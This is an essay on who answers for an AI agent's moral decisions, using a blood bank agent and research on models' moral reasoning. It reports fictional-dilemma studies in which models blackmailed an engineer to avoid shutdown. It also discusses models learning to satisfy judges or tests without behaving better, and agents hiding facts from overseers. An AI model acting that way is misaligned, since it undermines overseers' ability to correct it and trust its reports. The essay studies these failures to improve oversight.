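To answer fairly for an agent's decisions, a person needs authority, information, time and exposure to consequences. At the blood bank, different people may have these. The duty doctor is exposed to consequences because her name is on the rota. The director has the authority to restrict the agent or switch it off. The developers know most about how it fails. If the inquiry questions only the doctor, it will learn little about why the agent was running.

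A person held accountable for using an AI agent must have had the authority to refuse it. If a health ministry bought an agent and ordered every blood bank to use it, it would be unfair to hold a blood bank's director accountable for that decision, and an inquiry should question the ministry too. The director could still be held accountable for how she staffed the night shift.

The director also needs to know what the agent does when she is not watching. Test results and logs help, as do reports of serious mistakes it nearly made, which staff may not file if nobody died. A hospital could require developers to disclose known faults as a condition of purchase. Without a requirement like this, the director might not learn until the inquiry that the agent gives too much weight to the word "urgent".

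An approval can be meaningless if the person giving it has too little time to think. Suppose the agent handles 300 releases a night and the doctor needs two minutes to consider each one properly. Considering them all would take ten hours, longer than an eight-hour shift. She will either slow the service down or start approving releases without thinking. The director can fairly answer for the agent's general policy, because she has weeks before its first night to study how it decides, even though the doctor cannot fairly answer for all 300 releases.

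The last requirement, exposure, is easy for powerful people to avoid. A contract may pass the cost of errors to a supplier, and insurance may cover the rest, so a director loses nothing by being careless. Compensation paid this way still helps the family, but someone with authority should also have to face them or risk losing her position.

Exposing people to too much blame is also dangerous. If the director would lose her job over any death that followed a broken reservation, she would have a strong reason to replace the agent with the software lock. If a patient then died because reserved blood could not be released, she could say that the blood bank had followed its rules.

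## Whether ethical competence can be trained

Giving the blood bank's director authority, information and time will not help much if the agent she answers for decides badly. Separation depends on an AI system being able to make moral decisions well. Some philosophers, such as Véliz, predicted that a system that feels nothing would fail at this. In 2025 and 2026 researchers tested this ability in language models, and their results seem to conflict. Models can list the moral considerations in a case about as thoroughly as professional philosophers, but many models change their decisions when someone merely rewords the request.

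### What good answers cannot show

Good outputs show moral performance but cannot by themselves show moral competence. Julia Haas and colleagues, in a 2026 paper in *Nature*, traced this to what they call the facsimile problem. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) describes the problem as the risk that a model imitates the surface of moral reasoning without having stable commitments.

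Suppose the blood bank agent writes a memo explaining why a bleeding patient should come before an operation that can wait. The agent may have weighed the two patients' needs, or it may have followed hundreds of similar memos in its training data in which the bleeding patient came first. The memo could be identical in both cases, so to find out more, the director would have to change the facts. She could add that the bleeding patient's hospital has found its own supply of blood, and see whether the agent changes its decision.

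Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) argue in *Discerning What Matters* that nobody would call a system good at maths just because it perfectly predicted people's answers to maths questions, since it would repeat their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller. Yet Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, find that existing evaluations of moral competence focus mainly on whether models match human judgments.

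Fluent language adds to the problem. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon et al., 2026) uses the term "linguistic pareidolia" for the tendency to perceive a mind behind humanlike language, much as people see faces in clouds. A director who reads a thoughtful memo may trust the agent that wrote it more than the memo warrants.

### Noticing what matters

Kilov and colleagues divide moral competence into five abilities:

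1. Identifying the morally relevant features of a situation.
2. Judging how important each feature is.
3. Explaining why each feature matters.
4. Combining these reasons into an overall judgment.
5. Recognising what further information would help.

In their first experiment, six models from early 2025 or earlier, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, responded to twelve cases from published collections. People without training in philosophy responded to the same cases, and the researchers kept the best human response to each. Another 590 people compared the responses in pairs. No model did significantly worse than the humans on any of the five abilities, and four of the six did better at identifying the morally relevant features.

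The published cases had made the relevant features easy to identify, because people who write moral test cases usually leave out irrelevant facts and use words such as "steal" or "lie" that show what is at stake. For their second experiment, Kilov and colleagues prepared twelve new cases that buried the relevant facts among irrelevant ones and avoided morally loaded words. This time three of the six models did significantly worse than lay people at identifying the relevant features, and two of those three also did worse at weighing them. The models explained their reasons and reached conclusions about as well as people did.

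The gap was modest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst at identifying relevant features, and its score implies that assessors would prefer its answer to the lay person's about 41% of the time. The assessors were also lay people, and they rated professional philosophers no higher than anyone else. Perhaps studying ethics does not help people notice what matters, or perhaps the assessors could not recognise a better answer.

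Even a modest weakness of this kind could be serious at the blood bank. Overnight the agent receives temperature alarms, delivery notices and courier messages. A surgeon mentions in one line of a message that the operation can wait until Thursday. An agent that overlooks this line could reason correctly from everything else it read and still let another patient bleed to death.

### The dispute over MoReBench

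*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested moral reasoning on a larger scale, with 1,000 dilemmas. Philosophers wrote a rubric for each dilemma, listing and weighting what a good analysis should do, such as identify a certain consideration or avoid harmful advice. Models wrote free-form analyses, and an automated judge decided whether each analysis met each criterion. Strong models met only about 60 to 75% of the criteria by weight.

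Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that this comparison is unfair. The philosophers were listing what an analysis should cover, whereas the models were writing essays, and a good essay does not have to mention everything. Zhu and Lazar therefore had each model do the philosophers' task, writing rubrics for 100 of the dilemmas. The same automated judge then checked how much of the philosophers' rubrics the models' rubrics contained.

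| Model | Score of its open-ended analyses (%) | Share of the human rubrics that its own rubrics captured (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9 | 89.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2 | 88.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9 | 83.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5 | 86.2 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 54.1 | 85.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.4 | 83.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.4 | 81.2 |

The first three are frontier models and the other four are small. All seven can evidently list most of what the philosophers thought relevant, but this ability barely distinguishes a strong model from a weak one. Llama 3.1 8B captured more of the human rubrics than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although its analyses scored 18 points lower. A longer list is also more likely to include whatever a philosopher wrote down.

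The models raised many points that the philosophers had not. In a sample of cases chosen to favor the philosophers, points that only a model raised outnumbered points that only the philosophers raised by more than two to one. Nearly half of the models' extra points concerned practical wisdom or framing, such as presenting both sides of the dilemma fairly, and Zhu and Lazar accept that some of these may not count as moral considerations. The models mentioned deception and manipulation far more often than the philosophers, who more often mentioned effects on someone's career, finances or reputation.

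Zhu and Lazar also think some of the philosophers' criteria were too demanding. MoReBench's instructions required each criterion to reflect what most good answers would include, but many criteria were tied to one line of argument or combined several demands. After GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote 44% of the criteria to be more general, the average score of thirteen models rose from 70.9% to 89.3%.

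Some of that rise probably comes from correcting a real flaw. But more general criteria are also easier to meet, and in this case AI models rewrote the criteria for judging AI models. After the changes, the small model Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2%, so the revised test would hardly help a hospital choose between them. Zhu and Lazar also point out that no human analyses have been scored the same way, so nobody knows whether a philosopher's essay would score above or below 70%.

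The results do not show how well these models would act. If the director asked the blood bank agent for a checklist, it might include the surgeons' reservation every time. When an urgent request arrives at night and nobody asks for a checklist, it might release the units without considering the reservation. It can be reasonable to leave a consideration out of an essay, but ignoring the reservation in a decision wrongs the surgical patient. The hospital could make the agent write its checklist before each decision, so that it would at least use what it knows. Zhu and Lazar say that a model might do well on their task and still fail in messier settings, and that their results do not show whether it judges for the right reasons.

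### Deciding the same way twice

Ethical competence also requires reliability. Libert and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in three simulated jobs. In one, the model monitors an industrial site and detects a chemical leak. An engineer asks it to enter a code that would trigger an intervention, but its instructions forbid this without a manager's approval.

Libert and colleagues did not assume that either choice was correct. They wrote five versions of each scenario that differed only in wording, raised the stakes in five steps, and ran every combination 100 times. They then scored four properties:

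- Stability: rewording the scenario does not change how often the model acts.
- Monotonicity: as the stakes rise, the model acts more often, less often or equally often, without switching back and forth.
- Decisiveness: the model does not choose as if by tossing a coin.
- Pareto viability: when extra information makes one option better for everyone and those in authority permit it, the model takes that option.

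If *p* is the share of runs in which the model acts, its decisiveness is 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*), averaged over the five levels of stakes. A model that acts in half the runs scores 0, one that acts in 90% scores 0.64, and one that always or never acts scores 1. Pareto viability is 2*c* − 1, where *c* is the share of correct choices when one option is clearly best. The overall score is the geometric mean of the four properties, so it is zero if any of them is zero.

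No model did well on all three jobs. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 on the chemical leak and 0.21 on a job answering a bank customer's questions about privacy. The models' average scores across the three jobs ranged from 0.53 to 0.75. Rewording a scenario changed how often a model acted by as much as 99 percentage points, and by more than 50 points in at least one job for eight of the nine models. The models responded more sensibly to rising stakes, with few reversals.

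At the blood bank, this instability would also be unfair, because two hospitals might describe equally sick patients in different words and only one would get the blood. Three scripted scenarios are too few to estimate how often this would happen in real work, but they do show that one good decision in a demonstration proves little.

A high score would not prove competence either. A software lock that a doctor could override would score a perfect 1, because it would ignore wording and stakes and release the units whenever a doctor permitted it. Libert and colleagues therefore treat coherence as a minimum requirement. They also warn that training models to raise the score might make them more rigid.

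### Ranking wrongs

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) looked for a different kind of consistency, called transitivity. If a model judges betraying a friend worse than telling a lie, and telling a lie worse than breaking a custom, it should also judge the betrayal worse than breaking the custom. A model whose judgments are not transitive cannot be choosing by a ranking from worst to least bad.

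Researchers gave five models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok, pairs of short descriptions of wrongdoing and asked which was worse. The descriptions covered violations of several moral principles at six levels of severity and were presented in two orders, giving twelve sets of choices per model and sixty in all. In 36 of the sixty sets, the model favored one consistent ranking at least half the time on every pair. In only eight sets did it do so at least 90% of the time.

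Reversing the order of presentation, which should make no moral difference, changed the ranking, or how the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one comparison, Grok's ranking almost reversed. But when Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices, four of the five models appeared to have a stable ranking much like most people's. For three of those four, the average ranking didn't match any of the individual sets it came from. A developer who reported only the averages would make a model look far more principled than it was.

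The models in this study answered without reasoning first, and Wasson and colleagues note that models can reach different conclusions when they elaborate. The findings may therefore have little relevance to an agent that deliberates at length before releasing blood, but they matter more for one that handles hundreds of requests a night and gives most of them little thought.

### Irrelevant feelings

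In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) placed mildly pleasant, neutral or unpleasant text before moral questions. For example, a model might read about a foul smell and then choose whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. When one option was clearly better, unpleasant text lowered Llama 3.2 3B's probability of choosing it by an average of 30 percentage points. Unpleasant text also made models judge people's conduct more harshly.

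Most of these models were small, and the effects were smaller in GPT-4.1, the largest that Shaw and colleagues tested. But telling models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help, and it made two of them more sensitive to it. Letting Qwen3-4B reason before answering did not help much either. In one case it treated a question about what someone should do as a question about what the user would probably do, and took into account that an unpleasant experience with a roommate might have left the user in a bad mood.

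Shaw and colleagues suggest separating fact-gathering from the decision, so that the model sees only the core facts of a case. The blood bank could convert each request into a standard form before the agent read it. This would remove a hospital's angry tone and much of the variation in wording. But somebody has to decide what goes on the form, and a form with no space for "the operation can wait until Thursday" would leave out the fact that matters most.

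People are inconsistent too. Shaw and colleagues cite experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower made them less so. A tired night manager might well respond to an angry phone call in ways she would not defend the next day. An agent should be compared with the people who would otherwise do the job, but the studies of rewording, ranking and irrelevant feelings did not test people alongside the models. The evidence so far supports the claim that models can identify what matters morally in most ordinary cases, but not that this ability is enough to leave one alone with a decision like the blood bank's. Developers have released stronger models since these tests, so a hospital would need to test the one it planned to use.

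### Teaching reasons

Developers can try to train these weaknesses away. The most detailed public account of such an attempt is *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic researchers had found that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The paper describes tests of ways to prevent this, mostly on Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

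The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI system faced a similar temptation and resisted it. This reduced the model's average rate of misconduct across three kinds of dilemma only from 22% to 15%. When they used examples in which the system also discussed its values and the ethics of the situation, the rate fell to about 3%.

Kutasov and colleagues next trained a model on conversations in which a human user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice. Although these conversations looked much less like the tests, where the model had to act for itself, they worked about as well as a set of test-like examples 28 times the size. The resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. Training on test-like cases, by contrast, had improved results on the tests but not on separate audits. A company could therefore teach a model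 to pass a test and thereby lose its best means of detecting the problem.

The quality of the advice mattered most. Claude produced it by drafting an answer and then rewriting it to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's document on how the model should behave. Misconduct stayed at 19% without the rewriting step, compared with about 1% with it. In other experiments, training on documents about these principles, together with stories about admirable AI systems, cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The benefit of the documents persisted through further training.

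These results are good evidence that training can shape conduct in situations it did not cover, and that explanations help it do so. They are weaker evidence about hard choices. Blackmail is plainly wrong, so the tests measured whether the model would resist temptation, not whether it could decide well between two patients with strong claims. Kutasov and colleagues also use "reasoning" to mean the explanation the model gives the user. A model that behaves better after learning to write such explanations may be acting on the reasons it gives, but the experiments do not establish this.

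Good conduct may also depend on superficial cues. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI system in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think the model partly stopped acting as the character its safety training had given it. A hospital that gives its agent a different name from the underlying model's should check that the agent still behaves well under that name.

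Stories about well-behaved AI systems had much less effect in an experiment by OpenAI. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes training a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AI systems that chose well. A second copy was trained on documents about AI systems that chose badly, and a third skipped this stage. On multiple-choice questions resembling the documents, the first copy did best and the second did worst. In realistic conversations, the two copies trained on documents mostly scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the third. When the copies worked as agents, the three did not differ significantly on average.

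Differences in method may explain part of the conflict. Both companies' material gave reasons for the AI systems' choices, so the presence of reasons alone cannot explain it. But Anthropic based its documents and stories on detailed principles and also used conversations to teach the model how to behave. OpenAI used an existing collection of scenarios and left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents. Stories may help mainly when other training builds on them. A developer cannot assume that a model will apply what it has read about good conduct while doing a job, and should test it on that job.

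### Learning without blame

People learn right from wrong partly by being blamed. When a girl takes her brother's toy, her parents tell her that she did something wrong and ask her how he feels. She may feel ashamed and want to make up with him. She may also protest, sometimes rightly, that the toy is hers.

Training can supply some ethical competence without holding the model accountable. It can mark an act as wrong, and experiments by Kutasov and colleagues suggest that training works better when it also explains why the act is wrong. It does not need to make the model fear disapproval, because it changes the model's dispositions directly. This supports separating moral decision making from accountability, because if a system could become competent only by being blamed and minding it, nobody could build a competent system that was exempt from blame.

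But a model usually cannot object during training, whereas a person who is blamed unfairly can object and perhaps change the other person's mind. If the training examples contain a moral mistake, the model will tend to learn it. The quality of training therefore depends on the judgment used to choose the examples. Kutasov and colleagues tried selecting examples with a scoring model that Anthropic used in training at the time, and got worse results than with their first method. They believe the scoring model could not identify good behaviour in these dilemmas either.

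Training and blame can also fail in the same way. A child who expects punishment may learn to hide what she has done, and a model rewarded whenever a judge approves may learn to satisfy the judge without behaving any better when the judge is absent.

Blame also comes from the people who were wronged, and they often know things that a developer does not. The family of a patient who went without blood may know that their local hospital always writes modest requests, so its patients tend to lose out. The agent will not learn this from invented cases, so somebody has to listen to the family and tell the engineers. A director who has to answer to the family has a reason to do this. Human accountability can therefore help to teach the agent even though nobody blames the agent itself.

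Suppose the engineers learn that the agent withheld blood from a patient who had once complained about the hospital. They could train it on a thousand cases of patients who complained. The results with test-like examples suggest that this might remove the agent's bias against patients who complain but leave a similar bias against patients who miss appointments. It would be better to teach the agent why a patient's past conduct is no reason to withhold blood, and then test it on cases with irrelevant facts that the training did not mention.

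### Whether retraining is a form of accountability

Someone might argue that retraining the agent after a bad decision is a way of holding it accountable, because retraining responds to a wrong, targets whatever did the wrong, and is meant to prevent a repetition. Schlick locates responsibility at the point where a reward or punishment would do the most good, so on his view this might be enough for accountability.

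Engineers also retrain systems that have done nothing wrong. If transfusion guidelines change, they will update the agent much as they would after a fatal mistake. A hospital can send a surgeon on a course because the technique is new or because she injured a patient. In the second case, the course may be part of holding her accountable, since her colleagues have judged her conduct and expect her to accept or contest their judgment. Retraining the agent need not involve any of this, and it can succeed even if the agent cannot understand that anyone has criticised it.

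Retraining also doesn't single out the agent that made the decision, so it would be a strange way to assign blame, though it is sensible maintenance. If forty blood banks run the same model, an update changes all forty copies, including the thirty-nine that had no part in the death.

Engineers could add a step in which they show the agent its decision, ask it for reasons and let it dispute their criticism. This would look more like asking it to answer for what it did, and on Shoemaker's view it might be appropriate for a system that no one can properly blame. It could also reveal errors in the criticism. But the agent would still have nothing to lose and could not compensate the family. The family can instead demand that the developers explain how they retrained the agent and why its original training left it with a grudge.

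## How the system should reason about its own role

Nobody will blame the blood bank agent for what it does tonight. Its developers may have trained it on documents explaining that humans answer for its decisions, or the director may have included this in its instructions. A system that can weigh reasons can also consider what follows from this.

If someone else will have to answer for an AI system's moral decisions, the system might conclude that it should keep those decisions open to that person's inspection. This is much harder to dispute than the conclusion that the system has less right to decide, which is arguable. It would be a mistake for the system to conclude that the outcome matters less.

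### Whether the outcome matters less

A patient who bleeds to death loses the same thing no matter who has to explain it to her family. People demand an explanation because her death already matters, and if it didn't, there would be nothing to hold anyone accountable for.

A subtler version of the mistake is to assume that the accountable person has already weighed everything relevant. If the director has considered a risk and accepted it, the agent may sometimes be right to rely on her judgment, but she cannot have weighed the needs of a patient she has never heard of.

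People seem to make this mistake, and the best-known evidence comes from Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale. In a study he published in 1963, an experimenter told 40 men to give a stranger an electric shock for each wrong answer in a memory test, using switches that ran from 15 to 450 volts. The stranger was working with Milgram and received no shocks, but 26 of the 40 men continued to 450 volts. In a later version, the participant did a supporting job while someone else worked the switches, and 37 of 40 stayed to the end. One man, whom Milgram called Fred Prozi, asked whether the experimenter accepted all responsibility. The experimenter said he did, and Prozi continued to 450 volts.

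In his 1974 book *Obedience to Authority*, Milgram argued that people can enter an "agentic state", in which they see themselves as instruments of someone else's wishes and stop feeling responsible for what they do. His figures support this only in part. After his experiments, he asked participants to divide the responsibility for the shocks. Those who had disobeyed took about 48% themselves, and those who had obeyed took about 36%. But both groups gave the experimenter nearly the same share, between 38 and 39%. The obedient participants put the difference on the victim. They may also have chosen these numbers to feel better about what they had done.

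Later critics have raised other doubts. In 2020, Gina Perry and colleagues reported from their study of Milgram's archive that participants who believed the shocks were real were more likely to stop. Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue that participants continued because they thought the research was worthwhile, not because they had become anyone's instrument. In Jerry Burger's partial replication, published in 2009, every participant who received the experimenter's bluntest order, that they had no choice but to continue, refused.

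An AI agent could fail in either of these ways. It might treat withholding the blood as the director's act and not its own. Or it might pursue the blood bank's aims so single-mindedly that it neglects a patient, without regarding itself as a mere instrument.

Under international criminal law, people can't excuse the worst acts by saying they were following orders. Under Nuremberg Principle IV, which the UN's International Law Commission formulated in 1950, a superior's order does not relieve someone of responsibility if a moral choice was in fact possible. Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, is a little more lenient. An order can excuse someone who had a legal duty to obey it and did not know it was unlawful, as long as it was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful.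 A subordinate's guilt is not reduced if the superior is also guilty.

In 1958, an Israeli military court gave the best-known description of a manifestly unlawful order, saying that something like a black flag flies over it. The case concerned border police who had shot dead almost fifty Arab villagers coming home from work after the start of a curfew they had not heard about.

These rules work partly by threatening soldiers with prison. That threat would be useless against the agent, but the reasoning behind the rules still applies. A soldier should not have shot the villagers even if he had known that only his commander would stand trial. Similarly, if the director told the agent to withhold blood from patients of one religion, it should refuse, even though she would be the one to answer for it. The law is much less helpful with the agent's ordinary hard choices, such as which of two patients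 should get the same blood, because neither option is manifestly unlawful.

### Whether the system has less authority

Lawyers have argued for decades about a role in which one person acts and another is supposed to answer for the act. Murray Schwartz, an American law professor, formulated the "principle of nonaccountability" in 1978. Under it, a lawyer who represents a client in court and follows the profession's rules is not accountable, even morally, for the client's ends or the means used to reach them.

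Schwartz confined the principle to courtroom advocates, who face an opposing lawyer and a judge. Lawyers who negotiate or give advice work without those checks, and he thought they should not be free to help a client reach an unjust result. The blood bank agent at night is more like the negotiator, because no one argues the surgical patient's side and no one reviews the release until morning.

A lawyer also has limited authority over the client's goals, but this has little to do with blame. If a father wants to disinherit his daughter, his lawyer can tell him that it is cruel but may not write a different will, because the money is his to leave. The lawyer would have no more authority over the money even if everyone agreed to hold her accountable for the result. The blood bank agent's authority likewise depends mainly on what the director has entrusted to it and what the patients are entitled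 to.

In 1986, Stephen Pepper defended the lawyer's detached role by arguing that if lawyers refused to help with lawful plans they disliked, their private views would govern what other people could do. That worry is more serious for a model that thousands of hospitals use, because every copy would have the same views.

David Luban objected that a role excuses conduct only as far as the institution behind it is justified. He thought the case for adversarial courts was too weak to excuse serious wrongs to other people. Gerald Postema argued in 1980 that lawyers who set their own moral sense aside at work will lose some of the judgment that good legal work requires. If something similar is true of AI models, training an agent to treat moral questions as someone else's business would damage the competence that separation depends on.

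Jurors show that people can have great authority with very little accountability. In 1670 an English judge fined the jurors who had acquitted the Quakers William Penn and William Mead, and jailed those who would not pay. One of them, Edward Bushell, challenged his imprisonment, and the Chief Justice ruled that a court could not punish jurors for their verdict. The ruling gave jurors more freedom to decide as they thought right, but no reason to care less about whether the defendant was guilty.

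A better argument for limiting the agent's authority is based on fairness. When people disagree about a policy, such as whether urgency should always override a reservation, those affected should be able to challenge or replace whoever sets it, as they can with a director or a health minister. Schmitz and Bryson's view that discretion should go with exposure to consequences also supports this limit. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) reach a similar conclusion for a different reason, which is competence. They write that people would have to trust fully autonomous agents with moral decisions, and may never choose to do so because current agents are so poor at making them.

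Both arguments are good reasons for the director to settle policy in advance. They are less useful to the agent at three in the morning, when the policy doesn't cover the case and leaving the units in the refrigerator is also a choice. If the agent concluded that it should never decide anything because it isn't accountable, it would still be deciding in favor of whichever patient the delay helped.

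Where a policy does cover the case, the agent has less to decide. Alrawashdeh argues that the triage nurse in her example would violate his professional duties if he acted against the hospital's guidelines. But responsibility for a flawed guideline passes to the people who wrote it only if the nurse applies it correctly and is acting in a legitimate role. Similarly, an agent that misread the policy, or stretched it to cover a case its writers had never considered, could not shift responsibility for the result to them.

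### Keeping decisions open to inspection

Under separation, the director has to explain decisions she did not make, and she can explain only what she can find out. An agent that hides what it did, or leaves no usable record, therefore undermines the arrangement that exempts it from blame. This reason for openness applies even if the agent deserves trust, because the director has to explain good decisions too.

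A human night manager who kept poor notes could still tell an inquiry what she remembered, and she could be blamed for the notes, but the agent may have no memory of the night beyond what it wrote down. A useful record would include what it knew, what it tried and failed to find out, which fact would have changed its decision, and any instruction it decided not to follow. For example, a note that it relied on a single message from a surgeon and did not check with the ward would be more useful to the director than a page on the ethics of scarcity.

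The record is limited as evidence because, as Tomašev and colleagues point out, the reasoning a model writes does not always match its internal state. They recommend monitoring the process as well as the result when a task is critical or the method matters. The blood bank's engineers could also check the log by rerunning the decision without the surgeon's message.

Juries deliberate in secret to protect jurors from revenge and help them speak freely to one another. The agent doesn't face revenge as jurors do, so jury secrecy doesn't show that its decisions need protection from inspection. A more serious worry is that an agent rewarded in training for records that look conscientious may learn only to please its readers. Developers would do better to reward records that prove accurate when someone checks them.

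### Protecting the person who answers

Knowing that a human will be held accountable can also distort an agent's decision in the opposite way, by making it too protective of her. Doctors who fear lawsuits sometimes practise defensive medicine, ordering unnecessary tests or avoiding risky patients. An agent that knows the director's job depends on its choices might keep the reserved units where they are, because few directors lose their jobs for honouring a reservation. It might also leave an embarrassing fact out of the log to spare her.

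The director's interests count like anyone else's, and losing a job is a real harm. But that harm is small compared with a death, and she accepted the risk when she put the agent on duty, while neither patient did. Concealing information to protect her would also prevent her from answering honestly.

A human's accountability for a decision should usually affect how the agent acts and what it records, not which patient it favors. It might properly decide between two options that are otherwise about equally good. For instance, if two routes for sending blood would serve the patient equally well, the agent should prefer the one that lets the duty doctor recall the blood if she wakes up.

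### Instructions that pass down a chain

The blood bank agent may take its instructions from other software. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind apply to this situation an idea about human organisations that the American executive Chester Barnard introduced in 1938. Once someone accepts an authority, she develops a "zone of indifference", a range of instructions that she carries out without questioning them. Barnard thought organisations needed such a zone. A hospital could hardly run if porters debated every request to move a bed.

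According to Tomašev and colleagues, safety training and system instructions set the limits of this zone for current AI systems. The model complies with any request that is not a definite violation. This may be tolerable when a person gives the request and sees the result. It becomes more dangerous when agent A passes a task to agent B, which passes part of it to agent C, because each may forward a harmful request that looks harmless by itself.

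Suppose a hospital manager asks an ordering agent to keep the hospital from running out of blood over a holiday weekend. The ordering agent requests forty units and marks them "urgent" so they arrive in time. The blood bank agent assumes that a doctor chose that word and asks a courier agent to deliver the units first. To make room in the van, the courier agent postpones a delivery to a small clinic, where a patient is waiting for blood. Nobody told any of the agents to deprive a patient of blood, and none of them broke a rule. Each could assume that whoever sent the request had already considered its effects.

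Human accountability does little to stop this while it is happening. The manager can answer for her request, but she knew nothing about the clinic. Only the courier agent could detect that a delivery would be late, and it had no data on how many of the forty units anyone needed that night.

Tomašev and colleagues propose "dynamic cognitive friction", meaning that an agent should recognise when a request is technically safe but ambiguous enough in context to need questioning, and then challenge the sender or ask a human to verify it. In the example, the blood bank agent could ask which patients needed the forty units. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that a model's tendency to please people and follow instructions may make it reluctant to object, much as a junior doctor may hesitate to correct a consultant.

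An agent that questioned every request would be useless. How much it questions a request should depend on what could go wrong and whether anyone could undo it. The agent could accept an order for printer paper without discussion, but it should question a request that would use up the last of a blood type.

To keep chains open to inspection, Tomašev and colleagues suggest that B monitor C and send A a cryptographically signed report on C's work. A would then check how well B monitors C. This would help an inquiry find out who passed what to whom. But a signed report that the courier delivered forty units on time would be accurate but would not mention the clinic, so the agents would also have to report the effects they noticed on people outside the task.

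### Published rules for models

Developers have begun to publish rules on whose instructions a model should follow. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that OpenAI gives every policy and instruction a level of authority. When two conflict, the model should follow the letter and spirit of the higher one. If a user asks for help making a bomb, the safety rule prevails because users and developers cannot override it. If a user asks the model to mock him, the model should generally do it because the policy against abuse ranks below his request.

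*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the early 2025 version, gives the order of authority as platform, developer, user and then guideline, with untrusted data ignored by default. It describes this as a "deontological chain of command", in which the model resolves conflicts by rank rather than by weighing consequences afresh. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list new guidance on teenagers and on false premises among the changes made on 18 August 2026, but no change to this order.

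The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* also describes the assistant as "fundamentally a tool designed to empower users and developers". A model that took this literally might reason the way Milgram thought his obedient participants did. But OpenAI pairs the description with a principle of minimizing harm, and it expects the model to refuse some requests from the people it is meant to empower, which an ordinary tool cannot do. OpenAI also treats the model's behaviour as only one part of its approach to safety, which is sensible if a model might misunderstand its role.

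Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its models on 14 September 2026. Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts for future models. The draft is 37 pages long, according to Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026).

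*Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) describes a draft code that ranks three sources of authority over Microsoft's models. The code itself comes first, then the policies of "operators", who build products on the models, and then users' preferences. Web pages, files and messages from other AI systems have no authority by default. A model must fail at its task if succeeding would meaningfully violate the code. Microsoft was not yet using the draft to train models, and planned to revise it after a six-week consultation so that it could guide development from 2027.

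Much of the draft concerns inspection and control. Hennis reports that models may not hide information from human auditors or resist correction and shutdown. Gibson (2026), in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, adds that models must keep their reasoning visible, and that any AI system they delegate work to must have limits at least as strict as their own. The delegation rule would stop an agent from getting around a prohibition by passing the task on. It would not have helped the patient at the clinic, because none of the agents in that chain exceeded its limits.

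Operators also "assume responsibility" for using the models appropriately. This fits poorly with the order of authority, since operators cannot change the models' highest rules. Suppose the agent refuses to release blood because it misapplies one of Microsoft's rules, and a patient dies. The director should answer for choosing the model and for having no backup. But it would be unfair to make her answer for the contents of a rule she had no power to override, so Microsoft should answer for them. Hennis notes that the hierarchy leaves everyone's obligations under law and contract unchanged, so a court would not have to treat rank as a guide to liability.

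Both companies' orders of authority settle conflicts between instructions. They help less when no instruction covers a case, such as when two patients need the same blood and neither the developer nor the director has said how to choose. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* makes a related criticism of OpenAI's examples, which often have so many considerations on one side that the right answer is obvious. Harder examples would show where the right answer changes. For a system like the blood bank agent, a developer could include an example in which every instruction permits both options and a human will be accountable for either choice, and explain what the model should weigh.

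### Testing for the excuse

Some experiments suggest that people restrain themselves more when they feel responsible. In a 1970 study by Harvey Tilker, participants watched someone else give apparent shocks. Those who were told they were fully responsible were more likely to object or intervene, especially when they could see and hear the victim. A language model is trained on many accounts of people who obeyed orders and blamed their superiors, and it can imitate them. In 2023, Gati Aher, Rosa Arriaga and Adam Kalai used a model to simulate participants in Milgram's experiment, and most of the simulated participants obeyed to the end. But a model that writes convincingly about obedient people won't necessarily behave like them when it is doing a job.

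The director could test the model she plans to use by having her engineers give it the same two hundred cases several times, changing only one sentence in its instructions. One version would state that the director will answer for every decision, another that the agent shares responsibility, and a third would leave the matter out. The engineers would need several wordings of each version, because Libert and colleagues found that rewording alone can greatly change how often a model acts.

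The engineers should compare how the agent decides as well as which patient gets the blood, because an agent that has learned the wrong lesson might choose the same patient but stop checking whether the operation can wait. They should also try Prozi's question in reverse, by having someone with the director's authority order a plainly wrongful release and add that she accepts all responsibility. Her promise should not change the agent's response. If telling the agent that the director is accountable for the decision leads it to keep a fuller record and changes nothing else, it has probably understood its role.

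## When the system should defer to accountable humans

The duty doctor answers her phone on most nights. Suppose the blood bank agent would release the four reserved units to a bleeding patient, but she tells it to keep them for the planned operation. If the agent defers, it follows her decision even if it still calculates that she is wrong.

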